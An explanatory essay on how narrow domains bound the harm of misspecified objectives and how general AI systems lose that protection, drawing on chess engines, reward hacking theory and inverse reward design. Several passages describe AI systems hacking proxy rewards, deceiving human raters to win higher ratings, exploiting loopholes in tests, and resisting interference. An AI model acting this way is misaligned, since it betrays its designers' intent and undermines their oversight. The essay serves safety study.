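# Domain restriction as a safety constraint, and its loss in general AI systems

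## How can a narrow domain keep a badly designed AI system harmless?

Domain restriction confines an artificial intelligence (AI) system to one kind of task by limiting its outputs, its surroundings or its competence. Chess programs and spam filters are both restricted in this way. Researchers call such systems narrow, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines narrow intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals in a narrow domain. A general system is competent across many kinds of task, including ones its designers did not foresee. The difference matters for safety because designers often give a system a goal that is slightly or badly wrong, and the resulting harm depends on what the system can do.

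Most AI systems fit a pattern that the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the standard model in *If We Succeed* (2022). People define an objective, and the machine works out which actions can be expected to achieve it. The objective is the quantity or instruction that the system is built or trained to pursue, such as a score in a game, the cost of a delivery route, or a request typed in English. Chess shows clearly what happens when the objective is wrong, because everything else about the problem is well defined.

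### An engine that counts pieces

Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, chose the game partly because it is "sharply defined" in both its moves and its goal. A perfect engine would use a function that gives +1 for a won position, 0 for a drawn one and −1 for a lost one. Nobody knows a practical function of that kind for chess, so Shannon offered an approximate score for a position $P$:

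$$f(P) = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p + \dots$$

Here $k$ is the number of White's kings minus the number of Black's, and $q$, $r$, $b$, $n$ and $p$ are the same differences for queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. The missing terms are small corrections for weak pawns and freedom of movement. The simplest engine tries every legal move, scores the resulting position and plays the move with the highest score. A better engine scores each move by the position after the opponent's most damaging reply, then plays the move with the highest score.

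The score $f$ is a proxy objective, an objective given to a system as a stand-in for what its designers want. Here the designers want the engine to win, but they give it a piece count to maximize. Shannon wrote that principles such as "a queen is worth nine pawns" hold only statistically, and that probably every one of them has counter-examples. He added checkmate by hand, giving the king a weight of 200 so that it would outweigh everything else combined.

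If a programmer keeps the piece counts but forgets the 200, the engine maximises the value of the pieces it has captured. This is misspecification, a difference between the proxy objective and what the designers want. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) expresses it as $\Delta(s,a) = \hat{R}(s,a) - R^*(s,a)$, the proxy reward minus the true reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. Given a choice between checkmate and an undefended rook, the faulty engine takes the rook. Against a strong player, it accepts a queen sacrifice that leads to its own checkmate. If the opponent is weak, it may capture all fifteen pieces and pawns other than the king, after which no move can raise its score and it moves aimlessly until the game is drawn under the fifty-move rule.

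That last game is a small case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, and their results suggest that writing a better proxy will rarely rule the problem out. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected score on it can never lower the expected score on the true objective. If the system may follow any policy, including one that chooses actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only when either it or the true objective is constant, meaning that it rewards everything equally.

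A flawed proxy can still be a reasonable one. In ordinary games, for example, the player with more pieces usually wins. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions of some ordinary starting policy. This correlation is weak protection, because *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found reward hacking even where the proxy and true reward had a significant positive correlation. The correlation was negative in only one of the four environments tested.

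So the engine is faulty, and faults of this kind are hard to avoid. How much damage can it do?

The action space of Shannon's chess machine, the set of outputs it can produce that have any effect, contains 20 moves when White opens the game, sixteen by pawns and four by knights. Later positions typically allow about 30. Its environment is everything those outputs can affect, including people. The board is part of that environment and has sixty-four squares, each either empty or occupied by one of six kinds of white piece or six kinds of black piece. A human opponent is also part of it, and the machine's play might bore them. A recommender system, the software that chooses and orders the items shown to each user, outputs little more than a ranking, but its environment is its whole audience.

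The reachable outcomes are all the results the system could bring about with its action space in its environment. Shannon estimated that chess has around $10^{120}$ variations from the starting position, but every one ends in a win, a draw or a loss. The number of variations doesn't affect safety here, because the worst possible outcome is a lost game.

This gives a harm bound, an upper limit on the damage a system can do that holds however wrong its objective is. Write $\mathcal{O}$ for the set of reachable outcomes and $H(o)$ for the harm in outcome $o$. Then

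$$B = \max_{o \in \mathcal{O}} H(o).$$

The right-hand side does not include the objective, so $B$ would be the same even if the engine were programmed to lose on purpose. The bound is also stricter than the usual measures of misalignment. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, for instance, averages the size of the gap $\Delta$ over the states and actions that a system actually visits, and this average can be small even when one rare state is ruinous.

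### The same engine with a bank balance and a keyboard

The owner might then connect the engine to a betting account. A short program bets on the engine to win its online games whenever it is ahead on piece count. The engine's code is the same and it still outputs only chess moves, but a lost game now costs money. Worse, the engine tends to lose from the positions that attract the biggest bets, because capturing a queen offered as bait improves its piece count but leads to a loss. If the account holds £5,000, the harm is at most £5,000 plus any credit limit.

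Widening the environment leaves the objective unchanged, but in a sense it changes the misspecification, because it adds states in which the proxy and the true reward can differ. The proxy gives a position the same score whether the account is full or empty, but the owner values the two outcomes differently, so in some of the new states the proxy and the true reward differ by the whole balance.

Next the owner connects the engine's outputs to a computer's command line, where typed instructions can run programs, delete files or contact other machines. The engine still maximises captured pieces, but instead of 20 opening moves it can now choose any string of characters the computer will accept. The worst outcome it can cause is now the loss of everything on that computer and everything accessible through its stored passwords and network connections, which might include the owner's savings or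 an employer's servers.

An engine of Shannon's type would almost certainly not do any of this, except by chance. Its search relies on a rule for working out the position that follows each move, and it has no such rule for commands, so it would output strings more or less blindly. Most would produce an error message, and very rarely one might erase a folder.

The piece count becomes a more worrying objective if the chess engine is replaced by a system that predicts the effects of computer commands as well as a strong engine predicts the effects of moves. The easiest way for such a system to raise the count is probably to edit the file in which the computer stores the board. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Steve Omohundro (2009) described a version of this. A chess robot built to maximise an internal register of games won could increment the register without playing chess. Changing its own score in this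 way does little harm to anybody else. But if the objective counts captures over all games, the system could also raise the count by running thousands of games at once against weak opponents, using other people's computers as well as its owner's.

### What "narrow" can mean

"Narrow" can refer to any of three limits on a system, which the example removes in stages. An output limit restricts what the system can emit, an environment limit restricts what those outputs can affect, and a competence limit restricts what the system understands well enough to exploit. The betting account relaxed the environment limit but not the output limit. The command line removed the output limit and most of what remained of the environment limit. The competence limit remained until the last step, which replaced the chess searcher with a system that can predict what commands do.

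The limits protect in different ways. Output and environment limits together determine which outcomes the system can reach, and therefore the most harm it can do. A competence limit leaves terrible outcomes reachable but makes the system unlikely to steer towards them, so it protects decently against exploitation but much less well against accidents.

In July 2022, a robot at the Moscow Chess Open seized and broke the finger of its seven-year-old opponent, AP reported in *Chess-playing robot breaks child's finger at Moscow event* (2022). In a video of the game, the robot captures a piece, the boy reaches out to make his own move, and the robot closes on his finger. Four adults then hurry over and struggle to free him. The president of the Moscow Chess Federation said that the robot had appeared at many earlier events without incident. The robot could injure the boy without understanding fingers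 or having a faulty chess objective, because someone had widened its environment from a stored board to a table with a child sitting at it.

Arguments about the danger of chess programs often depend on which limit the speaker assumes. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, relies on the search space, the set of possibilities that an algorithm examines. It argues that a chess program's goal is defined relative to the game of chess, so the goal has no meaning outside the game, and extra computing power cannot lead the program to pursue it there. The post is criticizing Omohundro (2008), a paper that opens by warning about a chess-playing robot. The post seems right about an engine of Shannon's type, because $f(P)$ has no value for a deleted folder.

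The post accepts, however, that if someone extends the search space beyond the game, one should expect the program to find the dangerous tactics. If someone teaches chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, it says, nobody should be surprised when the drone kills its opponent. In the talk, Omohundro made his claim about "sufficiently powerful" systems that can model the future effects of their actions. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether the chess programs that people actually build belong in the argument, and much less about what a program with wider reach and understanding would do.

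### Why the constraint is implicit

Shannon's formula has no term that penalises spending money or deleting files. No programmer would have thought to add one, since a chess move can do neither. The constraint is implicit because the designers rely on this limit without stating it. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky make a similar point with a toaster. Its designer meant it to make toast, but nothing in the toaster represents that purpose, so if someone puts cloth in the slot, the element heats as usual and the cloth may catch fire.

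Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, was harmless largely because all it could do was choose chess moves. Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain that its programmers had to give up predicting its individual moves, because a machine restricted to moves they could have listed in advance would have played no better than they did. They were still justifiably confident that its moves would tend to steer "the future of the game board" towards a win. They did not need to ask what else the moves might affect, because Deep Blue could not play draughts or even push a piece across a table.

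Because nobody wrote the limit down, it can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. If the chess engine's code had capped total stakes at £100, an owner who wanted bigger bets would have had to delete the cap, and a colleague checking the change might have asked why. Without a written cap, the owner removes the old limit on harm just by adding a feature that connects the betting account, while all the old code stays in place.

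The current literature also uses "implicit" in a second sense that is easy to confuse with this one. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that satisfy the letter of a request while violating "implicit safety constraints", meaning expectations that a user holds but does not state. An agent can violate such an expectation whenever it has the means, whereas the chess engine cannot act outside the game, whatever its objective, until somebody connects it to something else.

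Many current systems are already connected to the outside world when they are released. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an AI agent as an AI that plans towards goals and acts on its environment with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files, acting on the web and delegating tasks to other agents. The range of actions open to such an agent is much closer to that of a program with command-line access than to that of a chess program. This makes it more important to get the objective right. Russell writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that once systems leave artificial settings such as "the simulated chessboard", there is very little chance of specifying objectives so completely and correctly that more capable machines are sure to produce good outcomes by pursuing them.

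*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, states that misalignment in narrow AI may lead to inaccurate or unexpected output, while in more advanced and general systems the consequences could be devastating. On this view, much of the safety of narrow AI has come from unstated limits on what systems could output, affect and understand, and comparatively little from having the right objectives. A system competent across many domains loses those limits, so an error in its objective that would have made a narrow system lose a few games can do harm on a far larger scale.

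## Why would general competence remove that protection?

Parts of the argument are much older than general AI systems. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener began with machines that played draughts and chess, then turned to machines that might run a factory or a war. Later writers added claims about competence across many domains and about how hard it is to write down what people want. Each writer leaves out something that another provides, so this section takes them in turn before putting the argument together.

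### From board games to bottles

The simplest game-playing machines that Wiener described worked like Shannon's engine, with fixed weights for pieces gained or lost. More advanced ones reviewed the record between games and worked out which weights would have matched best with winning. A draughts machine of this sort could clearly outplay its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Chess machines still played only at the level of a fair amateur.

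Wiener thought that this kind of learning took away the designer's working understanding of how the machine reached its decisions, which made it harder to foresee "undesired consequences outside the frame of the strategy of the game". War has far more of these consequences than draughts, which has almost none. He argued that a war-fighting machine would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars to train it would probably have wiped out humanity already. If the rules for winning those games differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might sacrifice national survival to win on points.

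Wiener's other example, perhaps a more useful one, is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It could bankrupt its owner, who would find out about the unsaleable bottles six months after production should have stopped. The delay matters as much as the wrong objective, because a machine that works faster than people can follow may do its damage before anyone has a reason to switch it off. Wiener wrote that where people can't step in, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

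Neither machine is general, though. The factory makes only bottles, and the war machine has learned one kind of game. They are dangerous because one fills warehouses and the other controls weapons, whereas a draughts machine only moves pieces on a board. Wiener makes a good case that a wrong objective does more harm when a machine can affect more of the world, but he doesn't show that broad competence adds to the harm.

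### Contexts that nobody planned for

Bostrom and Yudkowsky make the argument about breadth. Engineers who build a nuclear reactor anticipate specific failures, such as a failing valve or an overheating core, and design the reactor so that none of them is catastrophic. Deep Blue's programmers could not anticipate its moves in this way, but they knew from the rules of chess exactly what counted as winning.

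Engineers can't list in advance the situations a general system will meet, so they can't write out the right behaviour for each one. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare such a system to humans. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but a person can watch both and learn to do either. People have even walked on the Moon, though their ancestors never had to cope with a vacuum. For a system with that sort of reach, engineers would have to specify safety through consequences, with a rule such as "X such that the consequence of X is not harmful to humans". That only works if the system itself can predict the consequences of its actions, which a narrow device such as a toaster cannot do.

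The argument convincingly explains why checking behaviours one at a time stops working. Bostrom and Yudkowsky say that a rule about consequences calls for a different kind of engineering, in which somebody has to verify what the system is trying to do. They don't say that such a rule must fail, and the argument doesn't show that it must.

Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* explains why the consequences are so hard to specify once a system leaves the simulated chessboard. The rules of chess define what each side wants, but a system that recommends medical treatments ought to reflect the preferences of patients, relatives, doctors, insurers and taxpayers, and nobody knows all of these at the start. Russell does accept a fixed objective where people can specify everything relevant "within the machine's scope of action". By that test, an objective that ignores money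 is complete enough for a machine that can't touch money, but becomes incomplete once somebody gives the machine access to a bank account.

Russell's central claim is only that designers cannot *guarantee* a good outcome, which does not mean that disaster is likely. Elsewhere in *If We Succeed* he makes a much stronger claim, that a highly competent machine and an imperfectly specified objective are enough "to assure catastrophe". The stronger claim assumes that a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective will acquire resources and defend itself against interference. Someone who doubts that assumption can reject the stronger claim and still accept the central one.

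### Listing what a system must not do

Designers might try to make up for an incomplete objective by adding prohibitions. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) explain in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* why this becomes unmanageable. The designer of a robot that carries a box across a room also has to tell it not to break the vase in its path. A program that removes a computer virus also has to be told not to delete files unnecessarily. The paper compares this with the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI of stating everything that an action does *not* change.

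Krakovna and colleagues wrote that without a reliable way to prevent such side effects, people could use AI systems only in narrow domains, where a designer can list every forbidden action. This prediction has held up poorly, since companies now release agents that browse the web and create files, and no designer has listed everything those agents should avoid. It holds up better as a claim that designers can rely on prohibitions only in narrow domains.

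A blanket prohibition would avoid the need for a list, and one obvious candidate is to reward the agent for being able to return to the starting state. But this reward fails to distinguish between irreversible acts once a task requires one of them. An agent making an omelette would lose as much reward for breaking an egg as for setting the kitchen on fire. Krakovna and colleagues tested the reward on small grid maps. In a room with a vase on the shortest path, an agent rewarded only for reaching its goal broke the vase every time, and adding the reversibility reward stopped it. In another room, every route required the agent to push a box irreversibly, and the agent pushed the box into a corner in every episode even with the reversibility reward.

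The researchers' method rewards the agent for leaving possible future tasks achievable, so if it breaks a vase, it loses the reward for any future task that needs the vase. This worked in both rooms, but on a map of a sushi restaurant, the first version of the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because eaten sushi would be unavailable for future tasks. The researchers fixed this by ignoring any task that would have become impossible even if the agent had done nothing. When they replaced the exact calculation with an approximation that could handle larger maps, side effects returned at rates of 0.12 per episode in the vase room and 0.22 in the box room. So a general rule can partly replace a list, at least on a very small map.

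### The argument in steps

Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. From Russell: outside artificial settings such as board games, designers are very unlikely to specify an objective completely and correctly.
2. From Krakovna and colleagues: designers can make up for the gaps by listing what the system must not do, but only in a domain narrow enough for the list to be complete.
3. From Bostrom and Yudkowsky: a general system acts in contexts that nobody foresaw, so nobody can complete the list for it.
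4. From Krakovna and colleagues again: more capable systems are better at finding and exploiting the gaps that remain.
5. From Wiener: when a machine's outputs affect more than a game, pursuing the wrong purpose can do serious damage before people understand enough to intervene.
6. Conclusion: a general system with a flawed objective can do serious harm, and nothing in its domain limits how much.

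Only the claim about unforeseen contexts requires the system to be general. The rest of the argument, including the bottle factory example, also applies to a capable narrow system with enough access. Russell's clearest example of a misspecified objective is the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, which are fairly narrow too.

Wiener's argument also depends on the assumption that the machine's outputs already affect the world. Without it, the conclusion doesn't follow, because an incomplete list of prohibitions is harmless if the system can't do anything harmful that the list omits.

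### Is competence enough without access?

The harm bound $B$, the harm in the worst reachable outcome, helps to separate the two. Expected harm can never exceed it:

$$\mathbb{E}[H] = \sum_{o \in \mathcal{O}} P(o)\,H(o) \;\le\; B.$$

Access determines which outcomes belong to $\mathcal{O}$, and therefore the value of $B$, so competence alone doesn't raise $B$. Competence and the objective together determine the probabilities $P(o)$. Suppose a system with expert knowledge of banking, chemistry and computer security can act only through the output channel of Shannon's chess machine, playing on a stored board with nobody watching. Its opening move is still one of twenty, and the worst outcome is still a lost game.

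This is less reassuring when the output is text that people read. A program that prints random characters could, by an extremely unlikely coincidence, print a message that persuades an employee to send it the company's passwords. That outcome is reachable, so $B$ was already high, and people were safe only because the program couldn't write such a message except by chance. A system that understands people can make the same outcome fairly likely without any new connection. For outputs that people read and act on, then, most of the protection came from limited competence.

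People also tend to give more competent systems more access. Deep Blue only played chess, so nobody had any reason to give it an email account. Russell expects general-purpose AI to be worth far more than a collection of narrow applications, because one set of software agents and robots could design bridges, improve crop yields or run elections. It can do none of this without access to the relevant equipment and records. Most of its value comes from that access, so owners will want to provide it.

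Competence removes the limit mainly when the system also gains wider access. The two will often come together, but an owner can try to restore the limit by withholding access from a system that is already competent.

### A reward that says nothing about lava

Designers can leave gaps in a reward function because they write it for the situations they expect. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot called Rob to reach a target quickly. She expects it to meet grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward that favours reaching the target and discourages crossing grass. Rob then meets lava. Because Alice never thought about lava, her reward gives it an arbitrary value, and Rob may drive straight into it.

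Rob's score for a route $\xi$ is $w^\top \phi(\xi)$, where $\phi(\xi)$ counts the squares of each terrain on the route and $w$ gives the value of each. One proxy in the experiments gave +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Suppose lava happens to get 0, and Rob has two possible routes. The direct route crosses three dirt squares and one of lava, scoring $1 + 0.3 + 0 = 1.3$. The detour crosses three dirt squares and two of grass, scoring $1 + 0.3 - 0.4 = 0.9$. Rob takes the direct route, which is worth −8.7 to Alice if her true value for lava is −10.

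The paper proposes that Rob should treat the reward as evidence about what Alice wants, and should remember which environment she wrote it for. It assumes that Alice is more likely to write a proxy $\tilde{w}$ if the resulting behaviour scores well on her true reward $w^*$ in the training environment $\tilde{M}$:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde{\phi}\right).$$

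Here $\tilde{\phi}$ is the average terrain count that Rob would produce in training by following $\tilde{w}$, and $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around, giving the probability that her true reward is $w$ once Rob has seen the proxy:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^\top \tilde{\phi}\right)}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\,P(w).$$

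$P(w)$ is Rob's prior belief, and $\tilde{Z}(w)$ sums the same exponential over every proxy that Alice might have written. The training map contains no lava, so the lava entry of $\tilde{\phi}$ is zero whichever proxy she picks. The value of lava is therefore multiplied by zero in both the exponential and $\tilde{Z}$. If Rob's prior treats lava separately from the other terrains, reading the reward leaves Rob's belief about lava unchanged, however carefully Alice chose her numbers for grass and dirt.

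Rob also has to plan differently. If Rob chose the route with the best average score, the uncertainty would not affect the choice, because this is equivalent to planning with one fixed reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw several possible rewards from Rob's beliefs and choose the route whose worst score is highest. If one of these rewards assigns −10 to lava, the direct route's worst score is −8.7 and the detour's is 0.9, so Rob takes the detour.

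The experiments used training maps of 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps with 5% lava. Robots using the new method entered lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally. The method still worked when Rob had no lava detector, only fifty numerical readings for each square, as long as the designer had fitted the reward directly to those readings. All the methods did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no label for lava, so it sometimes labelled a lava square as a target before the planner started.

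Rob is a narrow system, so the example doesn't depend on general competence, but it explains why broad deployment makes misspecification worse. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer (2018)* gives a more ordinary case, a self-driving car whose reward was written with clear weather in mind. The paper's remedy is to have designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and then combine these rewards as evidence of the intended one. This makes the designer's job easier and covers more environments, but it still doesn't cover an environment that is unlike all of them.

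Omissions can't explain every wrong objective. *Active Inverse Reward Design (2018)* says that inverse reward design assumes designers tend to choose proxies that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. The piece-counting chess engine doesn't fit this assumption well, because it plays badly even on the board it was written for.

The remedy also has a drawback. In the paper's own example, a robot that avoids unfamiliar terrain also avoids a giant pot of gold. Krakovna and colleagues criticize the remedy for the same reason. In effect, the cautious robot restricts its own domain to what its designer had in mind. That may be fine for a lawnmower, but a general system is valuable mainly because it can handle situations that nobody planned for. The same caution would prevent it from doing much of what people want it to do, unless it could ask for guidance.

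### Systems that understand what people mean

Rob doesn't know that people dislike driving into lava, but a large language model, trained on a huge amount of human writing, can explain why it's a bad idea without Alice's help. This gives a general system a protection that narrow systems never had, because if it understands what its users mean, perhaps it can fill in the missing prohibitions itself.

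Earlier writing on AI risk often featured machines that took wishes literally. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a device called the Outcome Pump brings about whichever future scores best on the user's wish. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre, which can happen without her surviving. The device also has a Regret Button and scores any future in which the user presses it as extremely bad, so it brings about a future in which a flaming beam kills the user before they can press it.

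In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 was evidence against part of this view, because it generally did what people intended and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. He thought that Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, researchers associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), should therefore conclude that alignment was easier than they had believed.

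Barnett's claim is narrower than many readers took it to be. He distinguishes between an AI understanding human values and people having a usable specification of them, meaning a function they can use to evaluate how good any outcome is. An AI might understand values perfectly but lie about them or say nothing. Barnett argues that GPT-4 was well on the way to providing the specification, because people could ask it whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as reliable as an average person's. He explicitly does not claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes.

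According to Barnett, MIRI usually replies that the difficulty was always in making an AI pursue human values. Soares has written that most of the alignment problem is "about pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", and that choosing the target is a much smaller part. A commenter on *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* illustrates Yudkowsky's view with an AI told to make humans happy. The AI puts everybody on a dopamine drip and understands that its programmers consider this a mistake, but it continues because nobody programmed it to do what they meant.

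Barnett replies that MIRI had also worried about the specification. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and called this "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes. He attributed the problem to an objective that left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett's quotations seem to support his account of the history, but he says people's current arguments matter far more than whether they were wrong ten years ago.

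The more useful disagreement is about timing. In "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care", Bensinger imagines programmers writing a goal into an early system that later makes itself superintelligent. The superintelligent system would understand human values better than the programmers do, but it would already be pursuing the goal they gave it. Barnett suspects that MIRI expected AI to understand language only shortly before it became generally intelligent, too late to help. He quotes a colleague of Yudkowsky's admitting that neither of them had predicted that AI would have GPT-4's ability with language so early. Because this understanding came before general intelligence, designers can use it while they are still choosing the objective, and Bensinger's scenario is no longer the only way to build a general system.

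Developers still have to get the system to act on its understanding of what people want. A reply in the discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* accepts that GPT-4 typically carried out instructions as intended, after training on human ratings of its answers. But ratings are also only a proxy for what people want, and a sufficiently powerful system might get higher ratings by deceiving its raters. Its understanding of people would help it do this. This is a theoretical worry about systems more capable than GPT-4, although researchers have since found capable language models exploiting loopholes in tests. Other critics doubt that a value function as good as an average person's would stay good enough once a much more powerful system began searching for outcomes that score well on it.

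### Why should general software obey its design any less?

One sceptical reader of Bensinger's essay asked why general software would fail so differently from narrow software. The reader argued that narrow software usually crashes, freezes or halts when it goes wrong, and a faulty self-driving car stops or hits something. The general AI in the argument is supposed to go wrong only in its purpose, while everything else works superhumanly well. The reader also asked why general software would always find a way round the limits its programmers set on time and computing resources, if narrow software keeps to them.

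The sceptic also argued that engineers who could build a system dangerous enough to threaten everyone should be able to avoid a fatal error of their own. On this view, a powerful system works only if its builders get what they intended thousands of times over, and a system that dangerous would have to be extremely good at detecting and preventing errors.

General software follows its design exactly as much as narrow software does. A chess engine designed only to count pieces follows its code perfectly when it ignores checkmate to capture a rook. A fault in the engine's search makes it worse at everything, including causing trouble, but a fault in its objective leaves it just as capable while pursuing the wrong goal. Engineers are also more likely to notice a fault in the search, because they can measure whether a program got faster or won more games. "Morally better" is much harder to define,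 so a project could make a program more capable without making it morally better.

The sceptic is right that generality alone doesn't make a program ignore a limit that its programmers wrote down and enforced correctly. A cap on running time still works unless the program can tamper with the mechanism that enforces it. Engineers also test whether systems do what people want, so they will often fix faults in the objective that show up in ordinary use. The faults most likely to survive are the ones that appear only in situations nobody tested, as with Rob and the lava.

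Barnett's argument weakens the claim that designers must list every prohibition, because a language model can supply many of the missing ones, including some for situations its designers never considered. His critics show that this helps only if the system acts on what it understands. Even then, understanding makes terrible outcomes less likely but still possible, whereas the limit the chess engine lost held whatever the engine was trying to do. Understanding gives no protection if the system's objective is wrong enough for it to disregard what people meant.

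## When can it be proved that a wrong objective does limited damage?

The chess engine was safe because it could reach only a limited set of outcomes, and a guarantee of that kind can be proved in one line. Guarantees that depend on the objective are much harder to get. Most of the theorems show how much such guarantees require, though a few give conditions under which a wrong objective is still worth pursuing.

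### A bound that ignores the objective

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of actions open to an agent, $a_0$ the action of doing nothing, and $\hat{a}$ the action that scores highest on the proxy objective. Write $R^*(a)$ for the true value of an action to the designers. The agent's loss compared with doing nothing then satisfies

$$R^*(a_0) - R^*(\hat{a}) \;\le\; R^*(a_0) - \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} R^*(a).$$

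This holds because $\hat{a}$ belongs to $\mathcal{A}$, so it can't be worse than the worst action in $\mathcal{A}$. The right-hand side is the harm bound $B$ again, with harm measured against doing nothing.

Giving the agent another action can loosen the bound but never tighten it, because the minimum true value can only fall or stay the same. The actual loss depends on which action the proxy ranks first. Suppose each action has a proxy score and a true value: doing nothing is (0, 0), A is (3, 2) and B is (4, −1). The agent picks B and loses 1, the most the bound allows. Adding C, an investment that would bankrupt the agent's owner and has a true value of −1,000, loosens the bound to 1,000, but the agent loses that much only if the proxy ranks C first.

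| Actions available | Agent picks | Loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, A | A | none (gain of 2) | 0 |
| Nothing, A, B | B | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing, A, B, C (10, −1,000) | C | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Nothing, A, B, C (2, −1,000) | B | 1 | 1,000 |
| Nothing, A, B, C (10, −1,000), D (11, 5) | D | none (gain of 5) | 1,000 |

If the proxy scores C at 10, the owner is ruined. If it scores C at 2, the agent behaves as it did before C existed. In the last row, the agent has the most options and does best. So a wider action space doesn't always cause more harm, but it can remove the guarantee that harm will stay small.

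Action C still carries some risk despite its low score. If the agent picks an action at random 1% of the time, it picks C about once in 400 decisions, and its average loss per decision rises from about 1 to about 3.5.

The bound applies to whatever action the agent ends up taking, so it also covers agents that fail to pursue their objective properly, as most do. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that a trained system almost never maximises exactly what its developers specified, because the model may be unable to represent the ideal behaviour, its data are finite, and training usually stops short of the best solution. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly warns against assuming that a failure came from the objective when it may have come from learning or execution.

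It has two practical weaknesses. It requires doing nothing to be a sensible baseline, which it isn't for a self-driving car on a motorway. It also requires somebody to know the worst reachable outcome. For Shannon's machine that is a lost game, but nobody could work it out with much confidence for an agent with a command line and an internet connection. Designers of such agents would therefore like a guarantee about the proxy itself.

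### Proxies that can never mislead

The definition of hacking from Skalse and colleagues compares policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected total rewards of policy $\pi$ under two reward functions, such as the proxy and the true objective. The pair is hackable if there are two available policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

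If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable.

When the agent can follow any policy, the theorem allows two kinds of unhackable pair. In one, a reward function is constant. In the other, both reward functions rank every policy in the same order, as they do when one is double the other. Neither case helps a designer much, because a constant proxy gives the agent nothing to optimise, and a proxy that ranks every policy correctly isn't wrong in any way that affects behaviour.

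A proxy can rank every individual action correctly and still be hackable if the agent can choose between actions at random. For example, suppose doing nothing has a proxy score and a true value of 0, action A has a proxy score of 3 and a true value of 2, and a new action E has a proxy score of 4 and a true value of 2.5. Both measures rank E above A and A above doing nothing. But an agent that chooses E 78% of the time and otherwise does nothing gets an average proxy score of 3.12 and an average true value of 1.95. The proxy is hackable because switching from A to this mixture raises the proxy score and lowers the true value.

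The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open subset. Roughly, this means that the set includes a policy whose action probabilities can be changed slightly in any way without leaving the set. Skalse and colleagues tried two natural restrictions, keeping only policies that score close to the maximum or only those that are nearly deterministic. Both sets still contain an open subset, so the theorem still applies to both.

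For finite sets of policies, however, such as all the deterministic policies in a problem with finitely many situations and actions, Skalse and colleagues proved that every true objective has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. They required only that two of the policies differ in their visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each situation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition by requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one line. The original condition is not enough when there are only two policies, because any proxy that ranks one above the other either matches the true ranking or reverses it.

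In the paper's example, a cleaning robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because no set of rooms that scores higher on it is worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because the robot would prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth twice as much. A proxy that rewards all three rooms equally is unhackable if their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. It becomes hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because the robot would prefer cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, to cleaning the kitchen.

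Having a finite set of policies doesn't confine an agent to a narrow domain. An agent that always gives the same response to the same input could have such a set and still control a power station. The theorem also guarantees only that some suitable proxy exists, and finding it could require knowing the true objective in detail. Shannon's chess engine could play deterministically and would still have a bad objective if its programmer left out the value of checkmate.

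Skalse and colleagues conclude that if the reward for a narrow task is a proxy for people's broader values, the two will be hackable against each other whenever the agent can choose among all policies. Rewarding a system only for a narrow task is therefore not a substitute for restricting its domain as a way to keep it safe.

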